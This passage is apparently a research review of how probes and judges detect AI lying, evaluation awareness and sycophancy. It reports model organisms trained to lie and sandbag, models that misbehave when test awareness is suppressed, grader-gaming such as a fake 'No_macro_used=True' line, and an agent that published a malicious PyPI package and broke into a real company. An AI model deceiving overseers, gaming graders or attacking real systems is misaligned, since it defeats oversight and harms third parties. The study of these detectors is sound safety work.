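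Coherence requires a model's beliefs to fit together. If a probe reads strong belief in "Paris is in France", it should read strong disbelief in "Paris is not in France". It should also give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model shouldn't believe that the number is both even and odd. However, a representation of what most people believe could be about as coherent as a representation of truth.

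Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion requires that one method of reading beliefs work across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers fails this test. They include the criterion for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently in every domain and still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use a probe trained on known facts to read its beliefs about anything else. The separate directions that Marks and Tegmark found for statements and their negations are weak evidence against uniformity.

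The fourth criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it decides what to write. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why this matters with a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says. These predictions are based entirely on information from the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own bad forecasts. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate answers that play no part in what the model does.

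Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by editing it, as they did in the Othello experiments. Suppose a user wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. The effect is harder to predict when researchers don't know the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they would say different things based on the same belief.

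The direction from *The Truth Was Never Gone* predicts the bit accurately, but there is only weak evidence that the model uses it. Adding the direction to the activations of the trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a Qwen model, adding it more strongly made 57% of answers truthful on trials where the bit was 1, but this may only have made the model more likely to answer 1. The paper therefore claims only that the bit can be recovered, not that the model believes it.

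### Trained liars that may not be lying

To test whether a detector works on deceptive answers, researchers need examples in which they know the model believes the opposite of what it says. Many studies get these from model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. The training might instead have convinced it that the sky is green, or taught it to say so without any belief about the sky's colour.

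A review of seven families of openly available model organisms found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three families, the creators had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these three contains models that do badly on tests unless the prompt includes a password. Their creators said the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, a lie detector that doesn't flag them is correct, but a benchmark would count this as a miss.

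Many organisms are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. Before any special training, it answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret objective. Across three sets of questions, it falsely claimed to have hidden goals or behaviours 17–27% of the time. An organism built on this model might deny its trained behaviour because it is unaware of that behaviour.

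Labels can also be wrong for lies that a model wasn't specially trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key behind the harm-pressure choices in Liars' Bench, and it flagged about 30% of the questions about hazardous science as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing answer. For 34% of the Llama responses labelled as lies, its answer differed from the key. The checking model makes mistakes too, but manual checks suggested a similarly high error rate in the questions. Bad labels may therefore explain some of the probes' poor results on these lies.

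### Thirteen models with a hidden belief

Cooney and colleagues built their own organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. They designed seven hidden behaviours and trained each model on each behaviour separately, then dropped one of the 14 resulting organisms because it did not lie consistently enough. Two of the behaviours involve a secret belief about the user's gender. In another, the model deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The other four include inventing academic citations and giving uncritical praise to anyone who seems to work at Anthropic.

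For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described it and told the model to deny it if asked. They had Claude write about 2,000 questions, some to bring out the behaviour and some to clarify when it should not appear. The base model answered these with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small edits for consistency. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Then they removed the system prompt and trained the model on the remaining transcripts, so that it would show the behaviour without instructions.

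One of the resulting models treats its user as female. When asked for a French translation of a message about going to the bakery and being pleased with the trip, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this. It then answers that it has no information about the user's gender, which an ordinary model could say honestly.

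The written reasoning doesn't prove that a model holds a belief, because the researchers trained the models to write it. A model could have learned to produce "the user is female" as a reflex, like the claim about the green sky. To check for this, the researchers tested the gender and maths models on new tasks where the hidden belief matters but the question doesn't mention it, including translations that depend on the user's gender. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. An earlier organism from Liars' Bench that was supposed to believe its user was male assumed this 49% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, some of which disguised the maths as a puzzle in words.

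Even a perfectly consistent believer would score below 100% on the gender tasks, since many can be answered well without assuming a gender. The results are good evidence that the models learned more than a set of fixed replies. But they don't distinguish believing that the user is female from following a rule to write as if the user were female, because both would produce the feminine "allée". By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the tests show that something affects behaviour across a range of tasks, but they don't locate an internal representation that a probe or concept library could read.

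Cooney and colleagues consider other ways to establish a belief. Researchers can state a fact in the prompt, as in the game with allies and rivals, but a model may not accept a claim it finds implausible. They can write the start of the model's answer and see how it continues, but an opening that gives away part of the answer might create the belief it is meant to reveal. Reading the belief from activations would require the kind of tool the researchers are trying to test.

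### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

The first of the four detectors is the standard probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions. For the second, the model is asked 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation, and a classifier checks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" on each one.

The third is a new probe called Did-You-Lie, which reads activations while the model answers a follow-up question. To train it, the researchers asked models which country a famous city is in, with system prompts telling them to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. They then asked "did you lie in the last message?" and trained the probe on activations at the word "yes" or "no". Honest models and models that stand by a lie both answer "no", so the probe can't classify every example correctly from that word alone. Earlier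 studies had also used follow-up questions, but most used probes trained without them.

The fourth detector is GPT-5.5 Pro, acting as a judge. It reads the transcript, including the model's reasoning but not the system prompt, and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

The researchers first tried the detectors on prompted lies. They collected trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each one again under two other prompts, one encouraging honesty and one encouraging lying. The 64 lying prompts covered motives such as pressure and role-play, and half of them also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general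 capability index and a detector's accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The trend had clear exceptions. For example, Kimi K2.6 had the highest capability score, but the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy on it was only 0.73, compared with 0.93 on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 27B.

The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives median scores.

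| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, after scoring 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies by the two base models.

By balanced accuracy, the standard probe performs close to chance and the new one is clearly better, but both have an AUROC of 0.75, so the standard probe still tends to score lies above honest answers. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that threshold seems badly placed for these conversations. An operator without labelled lies from the model would not know where to move it.

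To separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of the behaviour, the researchers gave the system prompts for the gender secret to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The standard probe and the unrelated questions still had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so they appear to be poor at detecting this kind of lie, whether it is trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the trained model. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents its lie. It may also have made the denial more automatic, in which case there would be less of a lie to detect.

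### The circularity and the two hopes

The judge scored 0.82 in large part because of how the researchers built the organisms. They kept only transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, trained the models on those transcripts, and then gave the judge the models' reasoning. When a model has written that it knows the user is female and should deny it, the judge can easily identify the denial as a lie. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first. A reasoning model that kept its intentions out of its chain of thought might be equally hard to catch.

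The problem extends beyond judges. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite, and any method of showing this is a kind of lie detector. Their test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can expose. If the lies that matter most leave no detectable trace in any setting, the test sets will not contain them, and measured accuracy will be too high.

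How much this matters depends on what people want from a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope and a strong hope. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general, because auditors will follow up its warnings in other ways. Researchers can test such a detector by checking whether it helps catch bad behaviour, without proving what the model believed.

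The strong hope is that a detector could support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". Such claims would be valuable because a single dangerous action can look like a mistake that is unlikely to happen again, whereas evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the weak hope is plausible but the strong hope is far out of reach. Even on prompted lies, the best probe on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. None of their model organisms was trained to evade the detectors, so a model that had learned to do so could be harder to catch.

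## Whether a model thinks it is being tested

To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to establish what the model believes. Suspicion of being tested seems easier to label, because developers know which prompts they wrote as tests and which came from users. They could sort millions of conversations this way without examining the model's activations.

Situational awareness is a model's understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Evaluation awareness is the narrower ability to tell a test from real use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

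An "evaluation" label could refer to text about AI testing, a prompt that looks like a test, or the model's judgement that it is being tested. Each can occur without the others. A model that summarises a paper on benchmarks need not think that anyone is testing it. A student's multiple-choice homework looks like a test but comes from a real user. A model may suspect a test when it reads ordinary business emails that seem a little too convenient.

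### Probes for test-like prompts

Asking a model whether it is being tested is a flawed method, because the question itself suggests that it might be. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead probed the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They built their probes from contrasting examples. In one pair, a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the researchers fill in the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. Both copies are about testing, so a probe can't separate them by topic.

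The researchers took the difference between the two groups' average activations for each of six training sets at each of the model's 80 layers, which gave 480 directions. From each set, they kept the direction that best separated prompts labelled "testing" from those labelled "deployment" (real use) in the Situational Awareness Dataset. The six AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The probe they chose for further experiments scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation.

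Those baselines were too weak to support the conclusion. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) trained a classifier only on the words in prompts from the same dataset, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests, so words like "choices" and "write" are almost enough to tell them apart. The classifier had an advantage over the probe, which had not trained on these prompts, but its score shows that a probe could do well here by detecting a prompt's format.

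Nguyen and colleagues then applied their probe to prompts used to study deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as test-like, along with 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of a set called AI Liar. They suggest that many safety tests already seem artificial to models. However, the probe also scored real users' maths questions as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems, so a high score may show only that a prompt looks like a test.

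Steering gave little evidence that the probes had found the model's own judgement of whether it was being tested. The researchers prompted Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The model's behaviour therefore responded to information about its setting, but these directions were a poor way to change it. Steering with SAE features recovered at most 25%, and a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so the recovery doesn't depend much on what a feature's name refers to.

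### Separating format from setting

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the format explanation directly in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers usually train a probe by contrasting benchmark questions with user requests, which differ in both setting and format. Devbunova added user requests that another model had rewritten in benchmark format, and test prompts written as casual conversation. The table gives the share of each group that two probes classified as evaluation.

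| Prompts | Trained on the usual contrast | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The first probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly. Rewriting user requests in formal academic prose, without the benchmark layout, barely changed its output, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than a serious tone.

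Training on all four groups removed most of the errors, which Devbunova interprets as the probe learning the underlying concept of evaluation. The choice of prompts makes this interpretation doubtful. The conversational test prompts are opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of dialogues, and a model that receives one has little reason to suspect a test. The probe may have classified every one as evaluation because it was trained on other lines from MuTual. If so, it learned to identify where a prompt comes from, which the model may never have considered.

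### Does test awareness grow with model size?

If larger models were better at noticing tests, safety results would become less trustworthy as models improved. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) used probes on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal of test awareness grows with size. The study excluded the Qwen family because of anomalous results. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen among its 11 models and found that, within families, the signal rose and fell irregularly or declined with size.

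Noël showed that one method can produce either trend. He wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as real use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Each pair gave a direction. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. With one test wording held fixed, changing only the real-use wording moved the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94.

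Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends mostly held up when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the scoring prompts. Six sizes of Qwen 3 also showed both positive and negative trends. Differences between the Qwen 2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in their scores. Much of the rest arose because the models' ranking changed with the wording, which more test questions would not fix.

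The way these studies score a model also flatters weak directions. The score is

max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

so a direction gets credit for its best layer, whichever way round it separates the groups. To see how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël took the examples Manek had released and calculated

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two halves of a pair and each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The random signs remove the distinction between the two halves. These directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Manek's score was 0.190, while the scrambled directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on how the prompts were laid out.

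Manek also reported that the best layer for detecting test awareness moves from late to early as models grow. Noël found that resampling the scoring prompts typically moved the best layer across about a quarter of the network, which is too much variation to establish such a shift. The positive trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported is better supported, since it fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël corrected for choosing the best of many layers. However, he could not rerun their models with other wordings.

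The model could still have a representation of being tested. Directions from different pairs of wordings were partly similar, with an average cosine of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But every test wording included an announcement of an evaluation, so the shared part could represent only that announcement and not any judgement by the model.

### Suppressing the signal in Claude

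Anthropic's system cards provide stronger evidence, because they report what happened to a model's behaviour when researchers changed the directions. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card (2025), Anthropic used 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence of the model's own misconduct. In more than 80% of them, the model's output stated that it seemed to be in a test. The model did not misbehave in any of the 100 scenarios.

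The researchers chose 14 directions that might support this awareness. Four were SAE features that had become more active on such scenarios during training: "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Six more had names like "Living in a simulation or dream". For the last four, the researchers took pairs of short prompts and subtracted the activations at the final token. In one pair, one prompt described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and the other described an AI simply having a conversation.

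Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misconduct from zero to at most 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features caused no misconduct. In one scenario, the model originally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. It deleted them when the direction from the "undergoing testing" pair was suppressed. The model may therefore have refused partly because it was aware of being tested, even though it never said so.

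Several of these features have names that would fit easily into a topical concept library, so topical features can influence what a model does. It is less clear that they do so by representing "I am being tested". The "Fake or suspicious content" feature promotes words such as "fraud", and suppressing it might make a model less wary of wrongdoing in any setting. Anthropic considers a similar possibility, that the directions mix test awareness with ethics, and finds it less likely because the prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad behaviour. That argument is weaker for a feature about fraud. However, in one audit with this feature suppressed, the model used data marked "DO NOT USE" while acknowledging that this broke the rules, so it had not simply stopped noticing wrongdoing.

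The effects of suppression also varied between tests, with a few cases of sabotage in one set of scenarios but no misconduct in a set about financial crime. In an earlier version of the model, without any suppression, the activity of the first four features only weakly predicted whether the model would misbehave.

Anthropic built three directions for Claude Mythos Preview from closely matched prompts. The first contrasted agents that did and did not recognise a test, the second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that did and did not behave differently when observed. As a control, the researchers used pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the three directions in an early version of the model moderately increased misconduct, mainly cooperation with users' harmful requests, but had little effect on deception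 or power-seeking.

The same system card describes a gap in a feature library. A user told the model not to use macros (small automated scripts), but the model used them and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Anthropic's tool for translating activations into sentences described this as a trick to mislead an automated grader. In another case, the model deleted a test file, and the tool detected reasoning about a grader across roughly 10% of the tokens. But researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of being graded, and they suspect their SAE was too small to have learned one.

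### Real targets mistaken for a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examines models that made a different kind of mistake about their setting. In a hacking exercise, each model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a secret. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet.

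Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called all this a simulation. It once wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that the environment was probably simulated.

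When researchers showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but discounted it in the context of the incident.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks to the model's belief that the targets were simulated. The later assessment retracts this because the company had relied on what the model said it believed. In the new experiments, when the model had stronger evidence that the internet was real, it said more often that its target might be real, rising from about 11% to 88% at one decision point, but it carried on with its plan about as often as before. Only an explicit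 statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

The model's activations did not settle what it believed either. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool that translates activations into sentences produced text suggesting the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence of unspoken doubt because the tool's output can be made up.

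A topical label such as "simulated environments" would probably have been active whether the model was accepting the idea or rejecting it. A label for test-like prompts would have been accurate, since this was a hacking exercise. Even a perfect label for "thinks it is being tested" would not have revealed the mistake, because Mythos 5 was being tested and knew it. Its mistake was the narrower belief that the PyPI site it was attacking was part of the test. A useful label would have had to record that specific claim and how firmly the model believed it.

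Claude Opus 4.7 would have needed yet another label, because it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers paused it and asked, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it acted against the target (69% before and 67% after), but a notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%. A detector for "believes its surroundings are simulated" would not have flagged Opus 4.7's attack on the company.

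### Labels from the true setting

These incidents also show that developers do not always know what environment a model is running in. Anthropic believed the exercises were offline and found the first three incidents only after searching about 141,000 transcripts. A fourth, from January 2026, became known in August.

More often, developers do know the setting, but the model may believe something different. Anthropic looked for test awareness in audits of Mythos Preview, after removing transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation. Every turn was part of a test, but only 7.6% showed signs that the model thought so, while 9.4% were ambiguous and 83.0% showed no signs. By this measure, labelling every turn "thinks it is being tested" would have been wrong at least 83% of the time. The measure is uncertain, since it relies largely on the tool that turns activations into sentences,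 and a separate probe for test awareness agreed with it only weakly.

If a probe is trained to predict whether the model is actually being tested, it may not learn whether the model thinks it is, because the two coincide in much of the training data. Training also favors the wrong property, since when the model fails to notice a test, the probe can still classify it correctly by using cues in the text that the model ignored. The probe's accuracy could then improve as it became a worse guide to what the model thinks.

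Researchers can take labels from the model's reasoning instead. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a language model to label an example as positive if the reasoning shows signs of recognising an evaluation. These labels are closer to what the model believes, because a test that the model doesn't notice no longer counts as a positive example. But they miss suspicions that the model doesn't write down, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that awareness of being tested or graded is significant and "not always verbalized". The hacking incident also raises the possibility that a model's reasoning expresses more confidence in a belief than the model has.

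Developers know which conversations are tests, so they can collect examples of tests and real use in bulk, which is harder to do with lies. But to separate the model's belief from the actual setting, they also need tests that the model mistakes for real use and real conversations that it mistakes for tests. Real conversations of this kind may be especially scarce. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work by Mythos Preview.

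## Sycophancy and other persona traits

Like lying, sycophancy can't be identified from a transcript alone, because it depends on what the user thinks and what the model would otherwise answer, as well as what it does answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's opinion. The reply "I think 18 − 12 = 5" is sycophantic if the model answers 6 when nobody suggests a number, but sincere if the model is bad at arithmetic and would have answered 5 anyway.

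Opinions have no correct answer to compare a reply with, so *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) counts a reply as opinion sycophancy if the model moves from a neutral position to endorsing the user's view. But a change of position isn't always sycophantic, because the model may have good reason to reconsider, for example when a user reports that a textbook contradicts it. A careful label would have to reflect why the model changed its answer.

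Flattery is easier to recognise because the compliments are in the text. A tone label like those in Atlas might pick up "You are brilliant", but not whether the agreement after it is sincere.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether models represent sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise separately. They wrote arithmetic questions, adapted eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then varied whether the user's claim was true and, independently, whether the reply contained praise such as "That was such an insightful question". They counted agreement with a false claim as sycophantic and agreement with a true claim as genuine. For each behaviour, they derived a direction from the difference in average activations between examples with and without it.

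In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical (cosine about 0.99), so these layers seem to represent agreement in general. By layer 25 the directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine about 0.07), but they partly converged again after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout.

Steering could also change each behaviour separately. Averaged over layers, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two by at most about 1 point. The direction for praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the other two by at most 0.4. The separation was less complete in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

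However, in the main experiment every sycophantic agreement was false and every genuine agreement was true, so the direction that separates them could represent falsehood instead of deference to the user. An earlier result counts against this, since the truth probes that Ying and colleagues trained on other kinds of claims did little better than chance on lies of this sort. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

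Agreement may itself include more than one kind of behavior. Baez and colleagues built conversations in which the assistant first corrects a false claim or declines to endorse an opinion, and the user then pushes back. They trained probes to classify whether the model gave in. The table gives the probes' AUROCs.

| Model | Tested on | Trained on factual claims | Trained on opinions | Trained on both |
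|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual claims | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual claims | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The steering vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. A library with one entry for sycophantic agreement would therefore suit Gemma much better than Llama. In Llama, a single combined vector reduced opinion sycophancy to 14% at best, while two separate vectors reduced it to 7%. Baez and colleagues caution that differences between their datasets may explain part of the gap between the two kinds.

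### Turning a trait's name into a direction

These researchers designed datasets for each behaviour. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, a method that automates the process for any trait that someone can name and describe.

Starting from the name and description of a trait such as "sycophantic", researchers write pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other its opposite. They also need questions that give the trait a chance to appear. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the recipe, uses five versions of each instruction and 20 questions. The model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair of answers only if the one meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and the other scores less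 than 50. The researchers then average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and compute

v = (average for answers with the trait) − (average for answers without it)

The result is a direction for a listed trait. It comes from a model acting out the trait, whereas the labels in Atlas come from text that discusses it. But it has the same weakness as the standard lie probe, which is that an instruction produced the behaviour. A model that agrees with everything because its system prompt instructs it to isn't abandoning its own answer to please a user, so the direction may partly represent role-playing.

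Persona vectors can change many traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the persona-vector recipe to 53 traits in two models. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and "intractable" if steering added less or the recipe produced no usable vector. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. Sycophancy, hallucination and hyperbole were among the traits that steering increased most.

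A gain of 10 points is a low threshold. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also the second model in the study, but the scores it gave followed the same trends as GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits, including sycophancy.

The recipe also needs a model that shows the trait when prompted. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused, which left no positive examples to average. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked on the original, so the failure did not mean that the original lacked such a direction.

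For most traits, *PERSONA* (2026) found correlations above 0.9 between steering strength and scores on a personality questionnaire. But questionnaires measure how a model describes itself, and Berg and Lulla found that steering can change that description without changing the model's choices.

A single "sycophancy" vector can work even if sycophantic agreement and praise have separate directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a vector computed as a difference of averages overlaps with the directions of all the behaviours present in the examples. It can therefore change several behaviours at once, but a drop in flattery would not show that the model had stopped agreeing with false claims.

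### Directions from lists of roles and emotions

Researchers have used similar methods to turn long word lists into directions. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude to list 275 roles, such as "gamer", "oracle" and "hive". For each role, three open models each answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per model. The researchers then averaged the activations on the answers that a judge considered in character. They repeated the process with a list of 240 traits.

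The role vectors differed mainly in how closely a role resembled the models' ordinary assistant character, with consultants and reviewers at the most similar end and bards and ghosts at the other. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of a model behaving normally minus the average across the roles.

A model's position on this axis can change during a conversation. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range along the axis reduced this behaviour. The axis therefore measures a property of the model itself, the sort of character it is currently playing, but not what that character believes or is trying to achieve.

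The directions for these characters probably don't come from assistant training alone. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted trait vectors from early versions of OLMo-3-7B, before developers trained it as an assistant, and found that these vectors still steered the finished model. At that early stage, a model has mainly learned to predict text by and about people.

This makes it harder to say whose trait a direction represents. Sofroniew and colleagues examined that question for emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each word, they averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.

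They also built directions from dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. The model used one set of directions for the emotion of whoever was speaking and a second set, nearly orthogonal to the first, for the emotion of the other speaker. Neither set was specific to the assistant, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

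A direction doesn't always track the present speaker's emotion, either. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol. The "terrified" direction was more active at a dangerous dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, though the user expressed no fear. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this activity as the model's assessment of the situation.

They also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their feelings or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so it may have learned quirks of the training dialogues. If Claude does track a character's lasting emotion, it may do so in a form that a linear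 probe on one token's activations can't detect.

A direction can influence the assistant's behaviour without being specific to the assistant. When a user said that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally suggested coincidence. Steering towards "loving" made it call the paintings a "profound gift", while steering away made it blunter than usual. Across a set of such tests, adding the "loving" direction increased sycophancy and subtracting it increased harshness.

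Some of these effects don't show in the model's wording. On coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time when it was strongly amplified. In one of the amplified cases, the model cheated but its writing showed no sign of desperation.

### Scoring training data with trait vectors

When a model reads a reply written by someone else, a trait vector may reflect that author's character. This is a problem for reading the model's own state but useful for checking training data, because a model trained on flattering replies may learn to flatter. Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to find examples likely to induce a trait, which is the closest existing method to labelling a corpus for sycophancy.

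Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give their formula as

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is a prompt from the training data, y is the reply in the data, y′ is the reply the model would currently write, and a is the average activation on the reply. Suppose v is a sycophancy vector. If the training reply scores 3.0 along v and the model's own reply scores 2.8, the difference is 0.2. If a milder training reply scores 1.0 and the model's own reply scores −1.0, the difference is 2.0. The second training reply is less sycophantic, but it would probably change the model more. Like the definition of sycophancy, the formula compares a reply with what the model would otherwise have said.

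Kowal and colleagues show how the formula relates to influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Their version estimates the effect of an example z on a trait:

influence(z) = g_v · H⁻¹ · g_z

The vector g_v gives how much the model's activation along v on a test prompt would change with each weight. The vector g_z gives the same for the training loss on z, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the loss. Kowal and colleagues simplify this by leaving out H⁻¹ and ignoring how the two inputs pass differently through the network. That leaves v multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which they approximate with the difference in Chen and colleagues' formula. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the simplified score and 1,170 seconds with the full calculation. Leaving out the model's own reply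 reduced the simplified score's time to 57 seconds.

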